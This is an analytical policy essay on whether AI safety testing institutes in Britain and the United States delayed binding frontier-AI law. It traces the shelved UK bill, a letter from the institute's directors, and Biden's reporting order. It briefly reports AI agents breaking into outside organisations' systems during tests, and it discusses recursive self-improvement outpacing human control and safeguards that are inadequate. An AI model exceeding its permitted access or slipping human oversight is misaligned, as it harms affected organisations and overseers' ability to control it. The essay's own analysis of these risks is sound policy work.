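AI was still a campaign issue three years after the American government set up its testing body and weeks after AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. If either step calmed voters, the effect was too small to prevent this. Other events worked against any calming effect, including the breaches by AI agents that Crowell & Moring expected to shape the new Congress's work on cybersecurity.

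Organised demand has survived too. In Britain the campaign group ControlAI was still pressing for the promised bill when City AM wrote, and its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, complained that every delay put people at risk. Lau and colleagues reported that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, had joined a new caucus that plans to help write AI bills. Leadership Now Project, an American group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reporting and for government power to halt the deployment of AI models that carry catastrophic risks. A successful pre-emption strategy would have led people like these to stop seeking AI law. Some others may have stopped, and no poll or list of campaigners would include them.

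## The case for building expertise before legislating

Defenders of the institutes can accept that testing may weaken the demand for a law and still want testing to come first. They argue that a government that legislates before it understands a technology will legislate badly. Sunak made this argument in October 2023, and his ministers expanded on it in February 2024.

### What the ministers argued

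Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on the day his government published its analysis of AI risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence services. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He said that only the companies developing the models were testing their safety, and that they were competing to build the best models fastest. He did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework".

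A government could accept all these reasons for having a public tester and still pass a law. Sunak's separate reasons for not legislating were the presumption in favour of innovation and his doubt that anyone could write sensible laws for something so poorly understood. He put the second point more mildly when journalists asked him about regulation that day, saying it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it", according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. If writing such laws is only hard, a government can assign more lawyers and scientists to it instead of waiting.

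Sunak also used the phrase "peace of mind" three times, once when telling the British people that their government was developing the most advanced protections of any country. If the crowding-out experiments apply to AI, this kind of reassurance lowers demand for the law he was putting off.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected on the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called Sunak's view of what people knew about AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. His objection is stronger for harms such as discrimination, which researchers had documented in systems already in use, than for the weapons and loss of control Sunak had warned about, where the evidence came from a handful of early tests.

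The UK government's February 2024 response kept the approach of its March 2023 white paper, which had asked existing regulators to apply five non-binding principles, such as fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. But the government now accepted that binding requirements would be necessary at some point. According to *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, ministers seemed to want these requirements to fill gaps in existing regulation and apply only to the very few organisations able to build highly capable general-purpose models.

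Ministers would legislate only when they felt confident. They promised an update on developers' new responsibilities by the end of 2024 but gave no other dates. The Conservatives lost the general election that July, so those ministers left office before the update was due.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expertise first rests on five premises:

1. A good law needs measures of risk, because legislators must decide which models to cover and what to demand of their developers.
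2. The state can get those measures only by testing models itself.
3. A working institute attracts scarce experts whom the government would otherwise not get.
4. Parliament can add legal powers later.
5. The chance to legislate will still be there when the state is ready.

The argument needs all five. If a law could supply the missing knowledge, for example by making companies disclose their test results, it would make sense to pass it early. If the chance to legislate disappears, the government will have trained experts for a law that never passes.

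### Duties without thresholds

A law that banned every model above a certain level of danger would need a way to measure danger, but many laws do not work like that. Britain's Online Safety Act became law in the same month as Sunak's speech. It puts duties of care on social networks, search engines and other online services, on a sliding scale, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Five months later the main obligations were still not in force, because officials had yet to finish the codes of practice and secondary legislation needed to settle exactly what those duties required.

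The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) made a similar proposal for frontier models. After gathering people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on a planned AI bill, the think tank recommended that Parliament leave thresholds, model access and reporting formats to expert bodies that could revise them. It suggested starting from the promises 16 companies had made at the Seoul summit that year. They had pledged to assess the risks of their models, define the level at which those risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded it.

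A government can require a company to set such a limit and keep to it without knowing where the limit should be. Legislators can also create a regulator without measuring risk first. In November 2023, a few weeks after Sunak's speech, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill to create one, though such bills rarely pass.

Defenders of testing first can reply that a general duty only postpones the difficulty. A developer could comply by setting itself a generous limit, and somebody would then have to judge whether that limit was reasonable. That judgment would require the measurements that legislators lacked when they wrote the law. Companies would also have to guess what the law expected of them, when many businesses wanted clarity. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported in 2023 that executives were asking for transparency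 and consistency that the government's hands-off approach might not give them.

A state needs expertise to enforce a law well, but much less to pass one. As with the Online Safety Act, officials could develop the measurements needed for enforcement after the law passes and before enforcement begins. Expertise has to come first only if the law itself sets precise limits.

### What testing cannot reveal

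Testing shows what a model can do under the conditions the tester creates. The Tony Blair Institute noted that many dangers depend on how a company builds the model into a product and who uses it, so it wanted a law to also cover monitoring and incident reports after release. A government learns about such incidents mainly from the companies, and a legal duty to report them would produce information that voluntary testing could not.

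A government still needs people who can understand the safety reports that companies disclose. A ministry without technical staff could not tell a careful safety assessment from a merely reassuring one, and would again have to trust the companies' judgments of themselves. Staff who have run evaluations know which results are easy to produce and which questions a company has avoided. Testing and disclosure therefore make each other more useful. A state that starts with a disclosure law learns from the beginning instead of waiting until its testers are ready, so the premise that the state learns only by testing is too strong.

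### Where the experts work

The British institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, which regulators that have been responsible for AI for much longer have not managed. It may have an advantage besides money, because its researchers can study unreleased models without having to handle complaints or prepare court cases.

But the government gave regulators little money to hire with. The Tony Blair Institute contrasted the £10 million ministers had provided to build existing regulators' AI skills with the £400 million set aside for the institute until the end of the decade. The figures cover different periods, so the annual gap was smaller than 40 to 1. Still, until a regulator has offered AI experts comparable jobs, regulators' failure to recruit them cannot show that they refuse to work for one.

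Expertise can also be lost before anyone uses it. The British government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on AI and data. It planned to make the centre independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute judged that this had made the centre less effective. UK AISI is likewise part of a government department. Unless legislation protects it, a minister who loses interest could cut its staff, and their expertise would not be available for a later bill.

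### Adding force to a body built on consent

Sunak told the Royal Society that AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". If that trust is UK AISI's main asset, the institute has a reason to refuse any power that might damage it. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to give UK AISI a statutory footing and independence from ministers, but insisted that it should not become a regulator, since that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. No published evidence shows that UK AISI has resisted legal powers, but its position became harder as the demand for rules grew. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October 2026 as treading "a delicate path".

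One solution is to give the powers to another body. The Tony Blair Institute offered the English health service as a model. There, the National Data Guardian issues guidance on patients' information and is independent of the health department by statute, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. The institute also said that frontier AI might eventually need a new regulator, though there was debate about whether to create one soon or wait for a later bill and give ministers interim powers.

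Leaving enforcement to a separate regulator protects the institute's relationship with developers, but it weakens the case for building expertise before legislating. If the government always intended a separate regulator to use the powers, that regulator will start without staff or experience, whatever the institute has learned. The institute could share its findings with the regulator, as the Tony Blair Institute recommended, but developers may be less open with testers if they expect the results to reach an enforcement body. Parliament can avoid this loss by compelling access, but the companies' goodwill then matters less, which removes most of the reason for keeping the institute away from legal powers.

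### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the risk of waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody foresaw what cars would do to cities, and by the time people knew, millions depended on driving.

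Both sides can cite the Collingridge dilemma. Sunak's question about laws for something nobody fully understood is the first half. Critics of the institutes rely on the second half, which is that while testers learn, developers gain customers, investors and political allies who will lose money if the rules are strict. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial share sale in history, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Its shareholders now have an interest in how governments regulate it, which many of them did not have in 2023.

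A law may still be possible after entrenchment, however. Two weeks after the share sale, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the American government to take powers to halt the development of dangerous models. The Business Times also reported that the midterm elections and public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Political opportunities can reopen, often after an accident, but a government that counts on this is planning to legislate after the harm, when developers will have much more influence over the law's content.

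Defenders of waiting can also point out that laws become entrenched. Companies hire compliance staff to meet a badly chosen definition, judges interpret it, and lobbyists defend the law's exemptions. An early mistake may therefore last for decades.

Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, this means a modest early law with a review date and limits that a regulator can change. Such a law would be easier to correct than a detailed one, and it would establish legal duties before the industry grew too powerful to accept them. A government could pass it while building an institute. His advice is harder to reconcile with waiting until AI is better understood, because he expected the important knowledge to arrive too late.

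### The letter to Andy Burnham

Three years of testing give some indication of what the expertise is worth. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, about the direction of AI development. The government published their warning the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter drew on the institute's own studies of models and safeguards, and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to a detailed report in the business publication Inc. Russia (2026).

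Their main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor without human involvement, and that system then develops the next. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", and thought that the use of AI in research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. Inc. Russia reported the following evidence for that view:

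- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. In February the share had been below 1%. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research.
- At OpenAI, an average researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year the figure had been about half a day.
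- In September the estimated cost of those agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was about twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting shares.

Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, but the directors thought partial automation was dangerous in itself. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to leave the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes those systems miss could affect later models.

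The institute has also measured the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete on its own. That length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026, with newer models, it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

The directors were blunter about safeguards. They wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. No known method would fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary.

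The directors also said that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what AI can do. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

The directors concluded from this that, if development continued on the same course, AI might improve faster than people could learn to supervise and control it. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this and did not claim to know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data could slow progress, as could the models' poor grasp of ambiguous experimental results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

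### Whether the expertise creates pressure for a law

The institute's directors would hardly have sent this warning if its only role were to reassure. The day after they wrote to him, Burnham read their central conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. This is the best evidence so far that a testing body can increase concern about AI. It also fits the model of pre-emption in the previous section, in which alarming findings from a tester make a law more likely.

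It is harder to say how much the letter added, because others were also raising the alarm. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for limits on AI on the day Burnham spoke. A cyberattack that Burnham believed AI had assisted had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Anthropic had itself published the 26% figure in September, so ministers could have known it without an institute. The institute's distinctive contributions were its measurements of cyber capabilities and its independent view that current safeguards were inadequate. Companies that sell AI models have less reason to volunteer that view and are less credible when they do.

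The letter also bears on the argument that legislation should wait. If a bill takes two years to prepare and pass, the cyber tasks that AI can complete become 8 times longer in that time at the older doubling time of eight months, and about 28 times longer at five months. A limit that experts chose when drafting began would be out of date before the law took effect. That strengthens the case for leaving limits to a regulator, but it gives less reason to hope that understanding will catch up with the technology if ministers wait. UK AISI's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. After three years of its work, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described progress as "much faster than anyone expected", and the institute's directors were still highly uncertain about where it was heading, so a government that waits until it is confident may wait indefinitely.

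Defenders of the institute can answer that without it ministers would know even less about how fast the field was moving. That is a good argument for having an institute, but it doesn't justify delaying a law until the institute's work is finished. The directors' most practical complaints concern problems that voluntary testing cannot fix. An institute that tests models shortly before release will miss a system that a company uses only internally, unless the company chooses to show it. The government did not need three years of test results to require companies operating in Britain to disclose such systems, because that legal duty would not need a threshold for dangerous capabilities. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers without a testing institute of their own.

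Little of the institute's work has been turned into rules. Britain still had no law on frontier models that could use its methods. The directors promised draft standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk, but Inc. Russia described these as voluntary. Parliament could use them as the basis for binding rules. On 30 November, however, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, and the only bill 10 Downing Street named was on cyber security.

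## The promised British bill

Britain is one of the few countries where critics can name the law they say an institute replaced. A British government promised a bill to bind frontier developers, described it to Parliament and never introduced it. UK AISI existed throughout, and whether it contributed to that outcome depends largely on when ministers changed course and what reasons they gave.

### A narrow bill for a handful of companies

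In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a large majority. The King's Speech later that month, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers plan for the coming session, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording somewhat more tentative. Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, said on 26 July that he would shortly consult on the proposals. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that he still hadn't done so more than a year later.

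Kyle gave his fullest description of the bill to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2024 (transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He wanted to turn frontier companies' existing safety promises into legal duties without changing their content: "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing." He said nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies.

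The bill would also make UK AISI an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day, and would set its objectives in statute. Kyle wanted to keep it out of "the rough and tumble of politics" and safe from interference by any minister, including himself. He did not want a general AI law because he thought a bill that tried to name every use of the technology would get bogged down. Existing regulators would instead deal with AI in their own fields.

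It is less clear what the bill would have required. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, companies would have had to hand their models to UK AISI for testing. Kyle did not tell the committee that, but praised the companies for their relationships with the institute. In an earlier remark that Olney quoted, he had said that the law would require frontier companies to release their safety data. These accounts suggest powers over access and disclosure, but none mentions a power to order fixes or block a release. The government never published a draft, so outsiders cannot check whether the bill included one.

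### Washington and the first delay

Observers had expected the bill by the end of 2024, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). On 15 January 2025 ministers repeated the manifesto commitment in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025). Donald Trump returned to the White House five days later. In February his Vice-President, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" at the AI summit in Paris, and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

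Later that month The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until the summer at the earliest. Computing, summarising the report, attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. One Labour source told The Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals" for what the law would look like, while another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

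These are anonymous accounts from one newspaper. If the first source was right, Kyle had described to MPs a bill that his officials had barely begun. But both sources described hesitation about the politics, and neither said that the government needed to learn more about AI before it could write the law.

Other observers also blamed Washington. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the delay to Britain's wish to avoid American tariffs. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described the delay as an attempt to please the Trump administration, citing the same Labour sources as The Guardian. A year later Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation discouraged other governments from acting. Much of the commentary seems to go back to the same few sources.

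### Copyright and the second delay

In June 2025 the government changed its plan. Tech Monitor, citing The Guardian, reported that Kyle would replace the narrow bill with a wider one covering safety and copyright. That bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources expected around May 2026.

Copyright was then the most bitter argument in British AI policy. Ministers had favoured letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush backed campaigns against the idea, and the House of Lords fought the government over it during the passage of a separate data bill. A government source told The Guardian that ministers could use the AI bill "to find a solution on copyright". The data bill became law on 19 June with very few provisions on AI and copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory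 Outlook*, so the dispute carried over to the AI bill.

The government gave itself nine months to report on the options. After publishing an update in March 2026, it told a Lords committee that it "no longer has a preferred option" and would not change copyright law until it was confident of the result, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Kyle had presented the safety bill as little more than a formality for the companies, but it had been waiting for a copyright settlement that had not been reached.

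Ministers may have merged AI safety and copyright defensively, because any AI bill would have given peers another chance to amend copyright law. When Kyle appeared before the committee in December 2024, he complained that the Lords had just tabled 230 amendments to the data bill. A narrow safety bill might have become a copyright bill against his wishes. That explains the merger, but not why the government didn't go back to the narrow bill once it had no copyright policy to legislate for, as was the case by the spring of 2026.

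### "That sounds like a no"

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that a minister told the Lords in November that he could not confirm the timing of any AI bill. On 3 December, exactly a year after Kyle's evidence, Kendall told the same committee that growth was her first priority and "overwhelming focus", according to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Asked for a yes or no on an AI bill, she said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". The chair, Chi Onwurah, replied, "That sounds like a no." Their exchange is the nearest thing to an announcement that the government had dropped the bill.

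Kendall had turned down a law for every use of AI, which Labour had not promised. Kyle had also warned against such a law, and his bill covered a handful of companies. Kendall mentioned growth, regulatory problems and protecting children online, but not frontier models, the one specific area for which the manifesto had promised binding regulation.

The written answers that followed were no more informative. On 18 December, the AI minister wrote that data protection, competition and equality law already regulated AI and that the government would act where those laws were not enough (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked in January for the bill's timetable, he replied that the government did not speculate about future sessions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

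Ministers did legislate on AI in the areas they chose. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, criminalises making or supplying tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse or fake intimate images. It also lets ministers make rules on illegal AI-generated content and on chatbots used for serious online offences. These rules are binding, as Osborne Clarke's summary shows, but they punish particular abuses and do not require a frontier developer to let anyone examine a model before release.

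The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills, none of them on frontier AI. One would put regulatory sandboxes, which let businesses try out new products while regulators temporarily relax existing rules, "onto a statutory footing". Kyle had used that phrase eighteen months earlier for developers' safety promises. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article from March, had predicted the omission and pointed out that the government had indicated that frontier AI needed primary legislation (an act of Parliament).

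In June the Labour peer Lord Watson asked why his party had dropped the policy in favour of what he called a weaker approach, regulating AI at the point of use (debate transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his account, sector regulation had taken the bill's place. He did not mention UK AISI.

### Autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that in September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights. The article, written by lawyers, reported no movement on a bill from Burnham, whose government had also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down AI in an emergency.

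The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill the same month. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI, which it defines as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the responsible human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources someone might use to build one. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Parliament was due to debate it on 13 November, but the government did not support it.

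Narayan, who now attended cabinet, spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would not rely on law alone, citing the factory laws of the early nineteenth century. Parliament had passed them to protect children, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people requires expert institutions as well as laws.

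The example supports his defence of UK AISI, but it also supports the case for a bill. The factory inspectors had laws to enforce, whereas Britain in 2026 has experts able to examine frontier models but no law requiring developers to let them do so. Narayan had to appeal to the developers' conscience, telling them "do not release the system" if they could not control the risks adequately.

Alongside the speech, the government said it would consider stronger legal protections, explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, and look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. Even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, such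 as operators of essential services, and not to the companies whose models caused the harm.

Burnham went further in his language on 30 November, after the warning from UK AISI's directors. As 10 Downing Street set them out, he wanted countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
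- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third correspond to powers over disclosure and access, which a British statute could create. Burnham chose to pursue them through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. He hopes its leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story. That would be more than three years after the manifesto. The United States is a member, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Even a signed compact would bind companies in Britain only if Parliament wrote its terms into law.

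At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies UK AISI's help with evaluation. The Budget had provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose tougher duties, including reporting serious attacks within 24 hours, on essential services, data centres and IT providers. The government's proposed amendment to the bill, which sounds like a response to the cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, puts no duty on AI developers and only commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

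Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Burnham acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough as AI develops. This left room for a law, but he did not announce one. Two days later, commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) discussed his shift on AI and Britain's influence at the G20, but his commitments still included no domestic bill on frontier developers.

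### Which rival explanation fits the dates

The British case passes the hoop test for substitution by effect. A government with a large majority had promised the law and had at least described its contents, so there was a real proposal that could be lost. But the institute was seven months old when Labour published its manifesto, so founding it had not stopped the party from promising a bill. Kyle praised the institute's work to MPs and immediately afterward told them that the time had come to legislate.

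Ministers restated their commitment to the bill on 15 January 2025, and The Guardian reported its delay in late February. The most obvious change between those dates was the American administration, so pressure from Washington, or fear of it, is the best explanation for the first delay. This explanation is weaker for 2026. By June of that year, peers were discussing Trump's new arrangements for reviewing powerful models before release. A British testing requirement would have looked less provocative than in February 2025, yet ministers did not revive the bill. They may still have feared retaliation, because Trump could support testing American models and still object to foreign governments requiring it. CAISI's tasks included opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

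The government pursued growth throughout the period, so the growth agenda cannot by itself explain the change of course. When Kyle described the bill in December 2024, he also told MPs that growth would be a priority for every department. He evidently thought the two were compatible, probably because the bill would only formalise what companies had already agreed to do. Growth became a reason for delay once ministers believed that even such a limited bill might deter investors. Many of those investors were American, so the growth explanation is hard to separate from the Washington explanation.

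Copyright accounts for much of the second delay, from June 2025 to March 2026. The dispute over it had already begun during the first delay but contributed little to it. The government's failure to settle on a copyright policy removed the reason for keeping copyright and AI regulation together.

Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. Ministers found room for 37 bills in the King's Speech of May 2026, and Parliament had just passed an act with several provisions on AI. The bill Kyle described had only two main parts. Ministers may have been shorter of attention than of parliamentary time. Jones thought that Starmer, then Prime Minister, was facing his hardest political test at the time of the speech, and Starmer was out of office two months later. The Financial Times wrote that Burnham had treated AI as "largely peripheral" on entering No. 10. That could explain a summer without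 progress on the bill.

Different obstacles held the bill up at different times during the 28 months from the first King's Speech to Burnham's statement, as often happens to government bills. The rival explanations leave open why nobody in government seems to have found the repeated postponements very damaging. UK AISI may have made postponement easier.

Lack of knowledge, the defenders' reason for waiting, explains almost none of the delay to the bill. Conservative ministers had been waiting until they understood the risks, and Kyle decided in December 2024 that the time had come. The sources who explained the delay two months later did not cite a gap in scientific understanding, and neither did Kendall in December 2025. Narayan came closest in February 2026, when he promised to act "where evidence shows further measures are needed", but by then the government had already delayed the bill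 for a year. If Britain was following a plan to test first and legislate second, it had reached the second step and stopped for other reasons.

### The institute in ministers' answers

Ministers did bring up UK AISI when asked about a law. The most revealing example is that February reply, Narayan's third *Artificial Intelligence* answer (2026). He wrote that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves a minority that should not. The promised bill was to cover the frontier models in that minority. Narayan cited no existing or planned law for those models. He wrote instead that the institute's work "complemented" point-of-use regulation and had deepened the government's understanding of the risks.

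Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records two more such exchanges. On 20 May, a week after the King's Speech, an MP argued in the Commons that voluntary commitments through UK AISI were insufficient and asked for enforceable standards. The minister cited point-of-use rules, the new powers over chatbots and the institute's international leadership. In July, a minister answering a Lords question on AI legislation cited the bill on growth and sandboxes, and then the institute, which she said gave the government "the best understanding of model capabilities". Both questioners had asked how the government would constrain developers, and part of each reply was about how well the government understood their products.

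A critic who alleges substitution would expect to see this, but a minister without a bill, whatever the reason, will list everything the government is doing about the subject. Without UK AISI, the answers would probably have been shorter, and there might still have been no bill. This is therefore weak evidence, which Van Evera calls a straw in the wind. It would be much stronger if officials had cited the institute when they decided to delay, and the accounts from February 2025 do not suggest that they did. The sources instead cited fear of Donald Trump. That reason is more credible because it is embarrassing, and someone trying to excuse the delay could have given the more respectable reason that Britain already had the best testers in the world.

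Outside the government, opponents of regulation have used UK AISI more directly in their arguments. In the June debate, the Conservative peer Lord Young argued that Anthropic had referred its Mythos model to the institute for testing because companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously, and that the referral was no argument for a regulator. Lord Harper, a minister under Sunak, also opposed a single AI regulator and singled out the institute as something Britain did well. But he wanted a short act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles.

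Watson drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. He said Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because it was dangerous, but a company that cared more about profit might decide differently. Both peers were describing a voluntary system that had worked, which Young took as evidence that a law was unnecessary. His argument is an example of voluntary testing weakening the case for a law. But he also objected to red tape for small companies and to losing Britain's place in the AI race, so he would presumably have opposed a law even without the institute.

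There is also little sign that UK AISI quieted the demand for a bill. Tech Monitor reported a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in 2025, in which 88% of the British public thought the government should be able to stop AI products that pose severe risks. In June 2026 Watson counted more than 100 parliamentarians who had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful models. By September the campaigners' own bill had moved from testing models to banning superintelligence, while the government held back its own mild bill. Campaigners might have asked for less if ministers had passed Kyle's bill in 2025.

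### A bill that would have strengthened the institute

Kyle's bill would have given UK AISI independence, objectives that only Parliament could change and, if the press reports are right, a legal right to test. By shelving it, the government kept the institute weaker and under ministers' control. Ministers were therefore not choosing between the institute and the law, which is a problem for the view that Britain has one instead of the other.

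Ten weeks after Kyle told MPs that he wanted the institute safe from any minister, his department used that control to rename it and narrow its remit. A statute might not have prevented the change, since a minister could have asked Parliament for different objectives, but it would have forced a public debate. In June 2026 Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that a government that shared Trump's view of AI could repurpose UK AISI or shut it down overnight. He had drafted a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that allots debating time.

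The promised bill is evidence that Labour did not intend the institute to replace legislation. A government that wanted to use the institute to avoid legislation would have been unlikely to propose a law built around it. Labour inherited UK AISI, praised it and wanted to give it legal force, then backed away over a different concern. The Conservatives who founded it are a separate case, because Sunak had said publicly that he was in no rush to regulate.

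Substitution by effect is harder to dismiss because of how Kyle presented the bill. To reassure companies, he insisted that it would not change what they had to do. In the lobbying model described earlier, nobody campaigns for a law that requires only what firms already do, and that is in effect how Kyle described his bill to Parliament.

Such a law still has value as insurance, because companies can withdraw voluntary promises. In the earlier invented example, the precautions are worth £60 million to campaigners, and lobbying costs £15 million and has even odds of success. If firms already take all these precautions but have some chance, r, of abandoning them without a law, the expected gain from lobbying is 0.5 × r × £60 million. At r = 10% the gain is £3 million, far less than the cost, and lobbying becomes worthwhile only when r rises above 50%. While voluntary testing seemed to be working,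 ministers and many of their critics could reasonably have thought r was low, and the bill would have looked like a formality that could wait until Washington calmed down or the copyright row ended.

UK AISI matters to this calculation because it was the main evidence that the companies were keeping their promises. Without it, nobody in government could have checked the companies' commitments, and ministers would have found it harder to set aside Kyle's argument that voters would not accept leaving such power to a voluntary code. This is an inference about how ministers weighed the matter, and no published document shows them doing so. If it is right, the institute made each delay politically easier, though it caused none of them.

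In September 2026 American developers withheld new models from British testers for a time, which showed that access could stop for reasons outside Britain's control. The obvious response was the bill Kyle had described, even if its reach abroad would have been limited. Burnham instead offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked the developers to cooperate.

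## The United States, 2023 to 2025: a testing body that outlived the binding rule

The United States, unlike Britain, had a binding rule for frontier developers, which lasted almost fifteen months. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, requiring companies to tell the government about their largest models. Two days later, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced US AISI, which would test models by agreement with their developers. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but kept the institute.

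### What developers had to report

Biden could impose duties on private companies because of the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of regulation, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require continuing reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. They had to report:

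- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Until the Commerce Secretary set a new definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in about 12 days (10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds). In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

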